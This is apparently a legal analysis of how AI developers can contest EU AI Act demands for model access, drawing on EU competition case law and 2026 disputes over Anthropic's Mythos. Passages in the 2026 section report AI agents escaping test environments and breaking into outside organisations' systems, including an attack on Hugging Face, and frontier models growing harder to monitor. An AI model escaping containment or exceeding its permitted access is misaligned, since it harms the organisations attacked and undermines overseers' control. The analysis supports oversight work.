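A company's only route to a neutral decision-maker is Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a decision addressed to it. The company has two months from notification to apply, plus ten days under the court's rules. The court can annul the decision for lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the Treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application, or misuse of powers. A claim that the product is not a general-purpose model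 concerns competence. The complaint about the weights would rest mainly on proportionality, the principle that an authority may not demand more than its purpose requires.

The developer can challenge the July regulation in the same case, because Article 277 of the Treaty allows a challenge to the general rule behind a decision. The AI Act mentions only interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The developer could argue that the Commission expanded its own power when it added weights and hosting infrastructure. That argument looks weak for the weights, since the Act's wording is open-ended and source code is nearly as sensitive. It is stronger for the power over logging, because switching off a company's security records goes beyond access to a model.

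Under Article 278 of the Treaty, filing an action before the EU courts does not automatically suspend the decision, but the court may suspend it if circumstances require. Article 279 allows the court to order any other interim measure it considers necessary. The developer can request either only if it has already filed its annulment action or files it at the same time. If the access deadline is two weeks away, a developer that wants relief before then cannot take the full two months it has to file the action.

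The President of the General Court normally decides on interim relief. To obtain it, the developer must show that it has a serious argument, that it would suffer irreparable harm before the judgment, and that the interest in suspension outweighs the interest in immediate access.

Irreparable harm will usually be the hardest condition to meet. The judge will want proof that the harm is probable, so the developer needs evidence of a specific risk to the weights, not just a general fear that any computer can leak. The Commission would try to rebut that evidence by pointing to the duty of secrecy that binds its officials and experts.

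A request to suspend the entire decision would therefore probably fail, but a narrower request might succeed. The President could suspend only the transfer of a copy of the weights and let evaluators work with them on the developer's premises. The court's rules also allow the President to grant a provisional suspension before the Commission has replied, which can be decisive when the deadline is days away.

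### Defending against a fine

A developer that misses the deadline gets another chance to argue its case when the Commission proposes a fine. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

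The developer can see the Commission's file only at this stage. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with others' business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts it names in advance can usually read the rest unredacted, but they may not share it with the company. The right of access excludes the internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel. A developer that contests a demand for weights before the deadline must therefore do so without seeing the evidence behind it, and may never see the internal discussion about whether the weights were necessary.

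If the Commission imposes the fine, the developer can also challenge that decision in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But under settled EU case law, a company that misses the two-month deadline for challenging the original decision generally cannot challenge it later. It could then dispute whether it failed to comply or how large the fine should be, but not whether the Commission had the right to demand the weights.

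The Commission has five years to fine a developer for refusing access. If the refusal is ongoing, the five years start when it ends. A new step in the investigation restarts the period, but the Commission can take no more than ten years in total, plus any time its decision is before the EU courts.

### Why the developer must comply first

Together, the EU's rules create a duty to comply first and contest later, though no EU text calls it that. The developer must grant access by the deadline and can be punished for failing to do so. Going to court does not by itself suspend the deadline. The developer can object to the Commission, but the deadline changes only if the Commission agrees. If it refuses, the developer's only way to have the duty lifted is to persuade a judge.

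AI & Partners' complaint was therefore only partly right. The regulation offers no way to contest the terms of access before complying, but the Treaty lets a developer go to court before the deadline.

The duty is also weaker in practice than on paper, because officials cannot seize the model and probably cannot fine a developer for each day of delay. A rich developer might refuse access, challenge the decision in the General Court before the deadline and wait for a ruling. If the court annulled the decision, a fine for disobeying it would lose its basis, and the developer would have contested the decision without first granting access. It would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover if it lost, and restrictions on its model in the meantime. A small developer could hardly take those risks, so the duty constrains it more.

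### A timetable for an imagined demand

Suppose the Commission wants the unfiltered model and a copy of its weights within 14 days, as in the running example, and opens the dialogue in January 2027. Periods under the regulation begin on the working day after the event that triggers them.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January 2027 | The AI Office opens a structured dialogue, and the developer offers testing on its own servers |
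| Monday 18 January | The talks fail, and the Commission sends its intended decision for comment |
| Monday 1 February | The ten working days for comments end, if Article 94 applies |
| Wednesday 3 February | The Commission notifies the developer of its decision |
| Monday 8 February | The developer requests more time, objects to an expert, and files its annulment action and application for interim relief |
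| Wednesday 17 February | The deadline expires, and the developer must hand over the weights unless the Commission has extended it or the court has suspended the demand |
| Tuesday 13 April | The last day for an annulment action passes |
| Monday 3 May | If the developer refused, the Commission sends preliminary findings and opens the file on request |
| Monday 24 May | The shortest permitted period for a written reply ends |
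| 2028 or later | The General Court probably rules on the access decision |

The dates for the dialogue, the filing, the findings and the judgment are assumptions, while the other dates follow from the rules. If Article 94 does not cover access decisions, the Commission could notify its decision on 18 January, and the deadline would fall on 1 February. In an urgent case, the Commission could skip the dialogue as well.

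On this timetable the judge has nine days between the application and the deadline, which is enough time to order a provisional freeze but probably not enough to rule carefully on whether a test requires the weights. A developer that expects a demand should therefore prepare its evidence during the dialogue, including a precise account of the harm and a working alternative to the copy.

If the developer hands over the weights on 17 February and wins its case in 2028, Article 266 of the Treaty obliges the Commission to take the measures needed to comply with the judgment. The Commission would presumably have to delete its copy of the weights and disregard any results that depended on that copy. The developer could also claim damages, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law and a resulting loss, which is difficult if the weights never leaked.

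## The first European disputes over access and scope in 2026

No access decision under Article 92 appears to have become public by late November 2026, so the Commission's strongest power over models remains untested. That year, Anthropic spent months negotiating over voluntary access to its Mythos models. After the Commission began sending binding requests for information, lawyers also questioned whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing.

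### Negotiating access to Mythos

Anthropic presented Mythos in April 2026 and gave about 40 partner organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. According to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute was the only partner outside the United States. No EU body was a partner, and the Commission could not yet order a developer to grant access to a model.

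OpenAI took advantage of the gap by offering the Commission a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse dates the first reports of OpenAI's talks with the Commission to 11 May. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said such an offer would be an ideal outcome of the talks with Anthropic too. But The Decoder reports that he avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic was refusing anything in May.

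Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, added to the pressure by calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Anthropic offered ENISA access on 31 May, after a meeting in San Francisco, and the Commission confirmed the offer the next day. The two sides still had to agree on the terms. Info.sk reports that one sensitive open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. The other accounts of the talks do not mention this, so it is best treated with caution. If the report is accurate, only a developer free to refuse could set such a condition, because a developer ordered to give access under Article 92 has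 no right to anything in exchange.

An ENISA spokesperson said in June that the agency had still not used the model, as Pulcini reports in *Cybersicurezza*. By then Anthropic had released two successors, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to an older and weaker model, so an agency that received only Fable 5 would have been testing the older model on the questions it cared about. The White House then temporarily restricted foreign access to both models, which made the talks harder.

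Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that once the AI Office had its full powers in August, information requests and "where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

On 10 September, 102 days after the offer, the Commission announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports, citing the Commission's spokesperson, that this access did not include the newest version, Mythos 5.1. According to an unnamed source, the British institute did not get that version either.

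OpenAI was much faster than Anthropic, giving ENISA access within about a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Astra was meant for release to customers, while Mythos was never generally available, and Anthropic did not control the American restrictions. ENISA had also been working with OpenAI's earlier models, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*, so the two sides presumably had less to negotiate.

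The Next Web describes the agreement as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work and traces it to Article 55. But the Commission's power to demand access comes from Article 92, and nobody has reported that it used that power. The agreement came less than six weeks after the power took effect, and the prospect of an order may have helped, but the Commission has not said so.

ENISA's access shows the weakness of relying on the developer's consent. Anthropic could leave out its newest version, and neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing. An order under Article 92 would have had to be more specific.

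The Commission may still have had practical reasons to negotiate, since an order for deep access would have been of little use if the AI Office lacked the staff to run the tests. Only about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In July, Virkkunen announced in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU would pay for more capacity to evaluate models, but aimed to have it ready only by 2027.

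The Commission might also have faced a legal objection. The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and Anthropic could have argued that Mythos was not on that market because almost all of the company's partners in the spring were American. There is no report that Anthropic did so, but a similar argument soon came up over the break-ins.

### The first binding requests

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before they told the public. The break-ins included the attack on Hugging Face and intrusions by Anthropic's models into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's powers took effect, a Commission official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian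 Express.

The first formal requests followed in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received theirs.

The AI Office sent two sets of questions. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data and, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the Office's informal talks. Some reports describe all of these companies as the subject of a safety inquiry, which exaggerates the Commission's first step.

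In October, the focus narrowed to OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Commission was investigating over the break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests. She had not verified the Euronews account independently.

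It is unclear whether the requests Euronews reported were new or the August ones. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to the developers of the most advanced models, and that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Her later account mentions only those requests and the November questions, so Euronews may have revealed who received the August requests rather than reported new ones.

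By sending formal requests, the AI Office took the step it would need before it could order an evaluation to check compliance, because documents that a company volunteers do not count as gathered under Article 91, however little information they contain.

On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen told four journalists in Lisbon about the questions. She said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

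The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. Another question concerned reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI had said this about Astra in the model's safety documentation.

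A company that doesn't know how many of its agents escaped cannot answer the Commission's first question accurately, even if it cooperates. This is a good argument for access to logs and infrastructure, but a weaker one for access to the weights, which would not show what an agent did last July.

### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

Lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption leaves the Commission with no power to investigate these incidents, Constantin reports. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before its developer places it on the market, and the agents broke out during tests.

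Virkkunen answers that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Article 55 gives her some support, since it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce dangers that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. A developer could hardly do that if the rules excluded everything before release.

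But the lawyers point out that Article 55 binds "providers", which Article 3 defines as companies that develop a model and place it on the market. The duty may therefore apply during the development of a model that the company later sells, but not to a model that it never sells.

The Commission could also argue more narrowly that the exemption ends when a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This reading would still exempt ordinary laboratory research but would cover harm to people outside the laboratory. Article 2(8) slightly supports it, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Answers to the November question about cases in Europe would supply the facts for this argument.

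But the wording of the Act fits an escape badly. Article 3 describes real-world testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data, and nobody planned for these agents to attack other companies. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a developer whose agent breaks into a company's servers has not supplied that company with anything. A court might still stretch these definitions to avoid leaving a dangerous gap.

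The strength of the objection depends on whether the model was already on sale in the EU when one of the developer's agents escaped. If it was, the exemption helps little, because it covers only what happens before release. The question is harder for a model that only the company's staff use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role" in the attack on Hugging Face. She argues that companies cannot assume such models fall outside the Act.

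Recital 97, an explanatory note to the Act, is the best support for her view. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and individuals' rights are unaffected. An internal model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products may well be essential in this sense. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself, so the question remains open.

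The companies might also object that the break-ins happened before the Commission could enforce the rules, although the duties for new models had applied since August 2025. That could be a defence against a fine for the break-ins, but it would not excuse a company that refused to answer questions in November.

For now, the Commission can avoid much of the dispute by asking about models that are already on sale. Article 55 requires developers to protect those models and the infrastructure behind them, so the AI Office has a reason to ask how a company secures its test environments. A demand for access would be harder to justify this way because it has to concern a particular model. To test the internal model involved in the Hugging Face attack, the Commission would have to show that the Act covers that model.

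Even then, the developer would have to comply first unless a court suspended the decision. The uncertainty in the Act would help it show that it had a serious argument, but not that it would suffer irreparable harm. The developer could therefore have to give access to a model that the court later finds the Act never covered.

### What the companies did

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have used the scope objection as a reason to stay silent. The reports attribute the objection to lawyers, not the companies, and Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the first requests. The replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies answered "without prejudice", cooperating but reserving the right to dispute the Commission's power later. A careful lawyer would probably have advised such a reservation, since it has no downside and answering without one could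 look like agreement.

Neither ECO nor Uuk mentions a court case. If the August requests were open to challenge, the period of two months and ten days for bringing a case ended in early November. For the November questions, it would end on 18 January 2027 if they were formal requests and the companies received them on the day the AI Office sent them. A recent case could exist without much publicity, because the EU courts usually publish notice of a new action some weeks after receiving it.

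The public record also does not show whether the Commission had adopted any access decisions. In Lisbon, Virkkunen described formal investigations as still possible, and the newsletter of 24 November describes the Commission as gathering information. The newsletter also reports an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to move from requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The signatories would have had little reason to ask for evaluations they knew were under way, but the Commission could have adopted a decision without announcing it.

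### Hungary's proposal for teams inside laboratories

Hungary has proposed a more permanent form of access, with EU safety teams working inside frontier laboratories. Martino Lena mentions the plan in a single sentence, without saying who would employ the teams or what they could see. Anthropic had already promised in September to let outside evaluators work within the company, but a company can set the terms of its own promise and withdraw it.

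A resident team could notice an escape as it happened, instead of learning about it from the press. It would also have access to models before their release, where the AI Act is least clear. This makes Article 92 a doubtful basis for the plan. The article allows access for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose and a time limit, and a standing presence has neither. The EU would need the companies' consent or a new law.

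A resident team would not end disputes over scope either. A developer could admit the team and then contest every meeting, log or unreleased model the team asked to see. Each dispute might be small, but the team would need an answer within hours, and the General Court cannot rule that fast. The proposal would therefore need someone who can rule on such objections from day to day. Martino Lena also points out that developers still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. A resident team could watch them make those decisions but would have no agreed standard for judging whether they were wrong.

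## European competition cases on inspections and information requests

If a developer takes a dispute over model access to the EU courts, the judges will probably look to competition law for guidance. The Commission has inspected companies and demanded documents from them in cartel and monopoly cases since the 1960s, and companies have already raised most of the objections a developer might raise. The main procedural law, Regulation 1/2003, lets the Commission order a company to supply information (Article 18) or submit to an inspection of its premises (Article 20).

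Competition cases follow the same Treaty rules on annulment and interim relief as cases under the AI Act. In an order about Facebook, the President of the General Court (2020) explained that a lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's demand because EU law presumes that the institutions' acts are lawful until a court annuls them.

### Refusing an inspection

The leading case on outright refusal began in January 1987, when the Commission ordered an inspection of Hoechst, a German chemical company it suspected of taking part in a plastics cartel. The inspectors wanted to enter the offices, examine business records and get explanations on the spot. According to Quimbee's *Hoechst AG v. Commission of the European Communities*, Hoechst refused because it considered a search without a judge's warrant illegal. The Commission then imposed a penalty of 1,000 ecus, the forerunner of the euro, for each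 day of refusal.

Hoechst filed its case on 16 February 1987 and also asked for interim relief (European Court of Justice, *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia de 21 de septiembre de 1989*, 1989). The President of the Court refused interim relief within six weeks (European Court of Justice, *Order of the President of the Court of 26 March 1987*, 1987). Days later the German competition authority obtained a warrant from a Frankfurt court, and the inspectors went in on 2 April. Hoechst had delayed them by about 11 weeks and paid 55,000 ecus for the delay.

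Hoechst lost the main case in September 1989. The Court held that a company may not decide for itself whether an inspection is lawful, and that the Commission's officials may not force their way in without the help of the national authorities. A national judge may check that the order is genuine and that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive, but only the EU courts may decide whether the inspection is justified.

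The Court also refused to limit inspectors to documents they could name in advance. It reasoned that a right of entry would be useless without a power to search for things the inspectors did not yet know about (English text of the judgment, published by CVCE, an archive on European integration). The Commission could use the same argument to defend open-ended testing, since evaluators rarely know beforehand which prompts will trigger dangerous behaviour.

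Complying later does not excuse an earlier refusal. CSM, a Dutch sugar producer, stopped inspectors from copying certain records, then allowed some copies on the second day and the rest after the Commission imposed daily penalties. The European Commission still fined it in *Commission Decision of 7 October 1992* (1992). A developer that withholds a model's weights past the deadline and then hands them over should expect the same treatment.

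The German railway company Deutsche Bahn revived the argument about warrants after letting inspectors in three times in 2011 and then contesting the inspections in court. In June 2015, the Court of Justice held that the Commission needs no prior warrant, because the EU courts can fully review the law and the facts after an inspection. A developer that demanded a judge's approval before any test would almost certainly lose that argument. It could more usefully point out that a later review protects a company only if the judgment can still repair the damage.

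### The sealed envelope

Companies have had more success in protecting correspondence with their lawyers. In 1979, the Commission ordered AM & S, a zinc producer in Bristol, to hand over papers that the company considered legally privileged. AM & S withheld them, challenged the order in court and gave the papers to the judges in a sealed envelope so that the Commission wouldn't see them. In May 1982, the Court ruled that EU law protects a company's communications with an independent lawyer if they serve its defence, and it annulled the order as it applied to the letters that met this test. A company has to show that a document qualifies for protection, but doesn't have to reveal its contents.

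The lawyer must be entitled to practise in a member state, so advice from a California law firm with no European lawyers would not qualify. This matters because many of the largest AI developers are American.

The envelope became a regular procedure through a dispute with two chemical companies, Akzo Nobel and Akcros. In February 2003, inspectors near Manchester found a memo that, according to the companies, a manager had written to get advice from an outside lawyer. The inspectors were unsure whether privilege covered it, so they sealed their copies in an envelope and took it away. They also found emails between the manager and an in-house lawyer, which they put straight into the Commission's file because they saw no case for privilege.

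The General Court set out the proper steps in its judgment of September 2007:

1. The company may refuse even a quick look at a document if it can explain why a glance would reveal the contents.
2. If the inspectors are not convinced, they may put a copy in a sealed envelope and take it with them.
3. The Commission must adopt a formal decision rejecting the claim of privilege before it reads the document, so that the company has something to challenge.
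4. The Commission must leave the envelope closed until the time limit for a challenge has passed. A company that sues must also ask for interim relief, because its lawsuit alone does not keep the envelope closed.

The last step makes the procedure weaker than it sounds. In October 2003, the President of the General Court ordered that the memo stay sealed until the judgment. The Commission appealed, and eleven months later the President of the Court of Justice lifted the protection. He reasoned that the Commission could not use the memo as evidence if it lost the case, so merely reading it would not cause irreparable harm.

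Akzo and Akcros then lost the main case. The General Court criticised the Commission for reading the emails at once, but the error did not affect the outcome because neither the memo nor the emails were privileged. In September 2010, the Court of Justice confirmed that privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers, because as employees they are less independent than outside lawyers. If a developer's in-house lawyers write a memo about a model's dangers, the Commission can probably read it.

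### Vague reasons and undeclared subjects

HeidelbergCement, a German building materials company, won the complete annulment of a Commission information request after almost five years. In March 2011, the Commission ordered it to answer a very long questionnaire about a suspected cement cartel. The company sued and asked for interim relief, which the President of the General Court refused in July. The General Court dismissed the case in 2014, but on 10 March 2016 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's decision.

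The Commission had described its suspicions so vaguely that neither the company nor the judges could tell whether the questions were necessary. The Court was strict about this partly because the questionnaire was so extensive. It also held that an authority must explain more precisely what it still needs when it already knows a lot, and the Commission had held documents from its inspections for more than two years.

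The victory brought HeidelbergCement little practical benefit. Nothing had suspended its duty to answer after July 2011, so it had presumably supplied the answers long before it won. The Commission had also closed the investigation in July 2015 for lack of evidence, so there was no fine to overturn. The company did recover its legal costs, and the judgment set a precedent that later companies could cite.

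Schwenk, another cement producer, won a narrower point in 2014, when the General Court annulled part of the Commission's decision because two weeks was too short to answer one set of questions. A developer given two weeks for a complicated handover could cite this ruling to support a longer deadline, but not a right to refuse.

Deutsche Bahn failed to persuade the court that the Commission needed a warrant to inspect its premises, but it successfully argued that the inspectors had gone beyond the subject of their inspection. They came in March 2011 to investigate discounts on electricity for trains. The Commission had also told them beforehand about a complaint against a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that ran freight terminals, though the inspection decision did not mention the terminals. The inspectors found papers about the terminals, and the Commission ordered two further inspections as a result.

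The Court of Justice annulled both of those decisions in 2015. The Commission may open a new investigation if inspectors come across evidence by chance, but here it had prepared them to look for it. Because the decisions were annulled, the Commission could not use what it had collected under them.

### Facebook and the virtual data room

Facebook Ireland, now Meta Platforms Ireland, obtained the most useful interim relief in these cases. The Commission suspected it of using data to harm competitors and asked for internal documents containing certain search terms, some of them everyday phrases such as "for free" and "not good for us". The two sides spent months narrowing the request, and the number of employees whose files Facebook had to search fell from 58 to 3 (Alessi, 2026, *T-451/20*).

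The final decision of 4 May 2020 still covered 729,417 documents and carried a potential penalty of €8 million for each day of delay. After an extension, the deadline was 27 July. Facebook sued and applied for interim relief on 15 July. Nine days later, on 24 July, the President of the General Court suspended the decision until he could rule on the application. The Commission had not yet filed its defence. The imagined developer also has nine days, so this order would be a useful precedent for it.

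In August, Facebook handed over about 88% of the documents, leaving 83,958 in dispute. In his ruling on those documents on 29 October, the President found that Facebook had a serious argument, because the search terms were bound to catch irrelevant documents and the Commission had offered no suitable way to sort them.

Most of Facebook's claims of irreparable harm failed, however. The President did not accept that showing confidential business papers to the Commission would cause such harm, because Commission officials must keep them secret. He distinguished earlier cases in which a competitor or the public would have seen the information. He also dismissed Facebook's fear that private litigants in the United States could then demand the papers. Facebook itself had said that, under American law, a company gives up legal privilege only by disclosing documents voluntarily, and Facebook was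 acting under an order.

The President made an exception for sensitive personal data, because the disputed files included employees' correspondence about medical and autopsy reports. He held that each additional reader could harm the people concerned, and that a later annulment would not make readers forget what they had seen. A company normally cannot rely on harm to others to obtain a suspension, but he accepted it here because the order required Facebook itself to find the data and hand it over.

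He therefore suspended the demand only for documents that contained such data and were unrelated to Facebook's business, and only until the Commission had set up a special procedure for them. Facebook had to identify these documents and send them separately. The Commission would place them in a virtual data room, an online space open to as few investigators as possible, with an equal number of Facebook's lawyers present. The lawyers could comment before the investigators added anything to the file, and a disputed document stayed out of the file while they explained their objection. If the two sides still disagreed, Facebook could ask a director in the Commission's competition department to decide.

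That last step is a weakness, because the director works for the same department as the investigators. But the President refused to let Facebook's lawyers decide which documents were relevant, since they could withhold evidence without the Commission ever knowing. Facebook could label a document as sensitive, and the Commission decided whether it needed the document.

The Commission added the data room to its decision in December 2020. On 24 May 2023, the General Court dismissed the main action, holding that Meta had not shown that the request was excessive or that the data room was inadequate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023). Despite the ruling, Meta's spokesperson welcomed the data room, Lincoln Daily News reported.

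Meta appealed, arguing among other things that the Commission should give companies safeguards equivalent to those in inspections. In February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, whose advice does not bind the judges, proposed that the Court dismiss the appeal. The judges were just starting their deliberations, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). The Commission had already ended its investigation of Facebook's classified advertising service in 2024 with a fine of €797.7 million, while Meta's challenge was pending, as CNA's *Setback for Meta as court adviser backs EU regulators in data spat* reports.

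### What a late victory restores

In most of these cases, the Commission had the disputed material long before the last ruling.

| Case | From the demand to the last ruling | The material in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | 2 years 8 months | Inspected after 11 weeks |
| AM & S | 2 years 10 months | Withheld from the Commission |
| Akzo | 7 years 7 months | Emails in the file at once, memo protected until 2004 |
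| HeidelbergCement | Almost 5 years | Presumably supplied in 2011 |
| Deutsche Bahn | 4 years 3 months | In the Commission's hands from 2011 |
| Facebook | Over 5 years 9 months, judgment on appeal still to come in February 2026 | Most supplied after 3 months, the rest subject to the data room where it applied |

EU law makes up for this delay mainly by excluding evidence. If a court annuls the demand, the Commission must remove the affected documents from its file and may not use them to prove an infringement. If the Commission uses them anyway, the court can annul the later decision to the extent that it relies on them. In the Facebook order, the President treated these safeguards as a reason to refuse a suspension, because unlawful use of the documents was improbable and the company therefore did not need protection against it in advance.

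Excluding documents from evidence is a good remedy for a company that mainly fears a fine, because the fine can then no longer be based on them. It does not help a company mainly concerned with secrecy, because officials have already read the documents by then.

### Objections to a model-access decision

A developer's best chance of winning outright would be to challenge the Commission's reasons. If the Commission ordered access to the weights and gave only the reason that it needed them "to assess systemic risk", the court could hardly check whether that was true. In a compliance check, the Commission will also have the developer's earlier answers, so the judges might expect the same precision they expected in the cement case.

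But the Commission can meet this standard fairly easily. In Meta's case it had to describe the suspected conduct, its possible effects and the products concerned, but it did not have to justify each search term. It might argue that it need not justify each component of a model either. The developer could reply that the July 2026 regulation requires a decision to name the components, which would be of little use if the Commission never had to connect them to its purpose. Even if the developer won, the Commission could issue a new decision with better reasons.

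The scope of the demand is harder to challenge. The General Court asks only whether the Commission could reasonably suppose that the material would help it, and Rantos adds that the Commission has some discretion over its methods. Under such a lenient test, the argument that queries would work as well as weights will probably fail whenever the Commission suspects concealment.

The General Court examined only the search terms that Meta had specifically contested, and Alessi notes that it could have annulled some of them and left the rest in force. Meta's appeal, summarised by EUR-Lex, challenges the court's refusal to assess the request as a whole. Until the Court of Justice rules otherwise, a developer should contest the demand for weights separately from the rest and explain why the Commission does not need them.

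Deutsche Bahn's victory would help a developer if evaluators go beyond their stated purpose. If a decision concerns biological weapons, the Commission should not brief the evaluators on a copyright complaint and have them search the training data for protected books. But if the model tries to break out of its test environment during a biology test, the Commission could probably open a new investigation, because the evaluators would have found this by chance.

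Secrecy is a weaker ground for interim relief than developers may expect. A judge who followed the Facebook order would not accept that letting Commission officials see a model's weights causes irreparable harm. The developer would have to show that someone else is likely to obtain the weights, such as a thief or a competitor with ties to an appointed expert. Facebook had no comparable argument about theft, because a model's weights are far more useful to a thief than most office correspondence.

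The developer also could not easily rely on the danger that stolen weights would pose to the public, because the judge looks for harm to the company itself. Facebook's exception rested on its duty to process other people's sensitive data. A judge could consider the public danger when weighing the interests on each side, but only if the developer had already shown that it would itself suffer serious harm.

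A demand for chat logs might bring the developer within that exception, because people tell chatbots about their health and political views. But the developer still might not get a data room, because the President limited Facebook's to papers unconnected with the company's business, and a customer's conversation with a chatbot is part of the developer's business. The General Court later refused to extend the data room to mixed documents. Rantos agreed, but noted that the mixed documents Meta had cited contained no sensitive data. Whether chat logs qualify for a data room is therefore still open, and it would be sensible for a developer to offer first to remove names and irrelevant conversations.

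### Why a test is harder to seal than a document

The sealed envelope works because a document's contents are already fixed. Officials can take a copy without reading it, which stops the company from destroying the evidence, and a judge can later open the envelope or send it back.

Similarly, an independent custodian could hold an encrypted copy of a model's weights while the court decides, so that the developer could not quietly replace the model with a safer version. But the copy would be another target for thieves, and holding it would not show the Commission what the model can do. Evaluators would still have to run the model to learn that, and they could not unlearn the results afterwards.

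A judge could seal the results instead. The developer's computers would run a fixed set of tests and encrypt the answers until the judgment. This might work for a standard questionnaire, but evaluators looking for hidden abilities choose each question based on the last answer, so someone has to read the answers as they come in. Sealing the results would also be hard to defend in the cases that matter most. If the sealed answers included workable instructions for a biological weapon, the public would remain exposed to the danger until the court ruled on who could read them.

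Delay also does more harm in model evaluation than in most competition cases. A cartel's emails from 2005 are still good evidence in 2010, and the Commission can still punish the cartel. A frontier model may be out of date within months. Mythos 5.1 was available by September 2026, about three months after Mythos 5. If a court took as long over a model as it did over AM & S's letters, evaluators might not get access until people had stopped using it.

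The data room is therefore a better pattern than the envelope, because it lets the investigation continue while limiting who sees the material. Wolters Kluwer's *Reconciling efficiency and protection of sensitive personal data in EU antitrust proceedings* predicted that the data room would inspire a lasting alternative. The President designed it for a single dispute, and another judge could design a similar arrangement for a model by ordering a small team of named evaluators to work on the developer's premises. However, the developer's lawyers could hardly sit beside the evaluators, because they would learn the test questions, which lose their value once the company knows them. This problem does not arise when a lawyer watches an official read an email, because the email stays the same even if the lawyer learns that it interests the Commission.

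Suppose the Commission tests a model under an unlawful order and discovers that the model can help someone carry out a serious attack, and then the court annuls the order. The competition cases suggest that the Commission could not use the result to fine the developer, but they do not settle whether it could use the result to restrict the model. In a competition case, the authority is usually proving an infringement rather than preventing an imminent danger.

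The Commission would probably want to issue a lawful order and repeat the test. The developer could cite Deutsche Bahn's case against that, because the Court annulled the later inspections when the Commission had obtained its grounds for them improperly. The Commission could avoid this problem if it had independent grounds for the new order, such as an alert from its scientific panel or results from another evaluator. Without them, the court would have to choose between enforcing the limits on the Commission's power and letting it act on a danger it already knows about.

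## American law on subpoenas, inspections and orders

An American company can often refuse an official demand and wait for the agency to take it to court. For some orders, however, waiting is expensive, and the company is expected to obey the order while contesting it. Which rule applies depends mainly on the statute behind the demand, and especially on whether penalties can build up before a judge has heard the objection. The Constitution limits how far Congress can go in making a company obey first.

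No American court appears to have ruled on an order to open a frontier model for testing, so a developer and an agency would have to argue from cases about other industries, including salt, hotels, coal mining and pesticides.

### Subpoenas that need a court

A subpoena is an order to hand over documents or to testify. When Congress lets an agency issue subpoenas, it usually leaves enforcement to the courts. If a company doesn't comply, the agency has to sue to enforce the subpoena, and the company can raise its objections then. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys a court order to comply.

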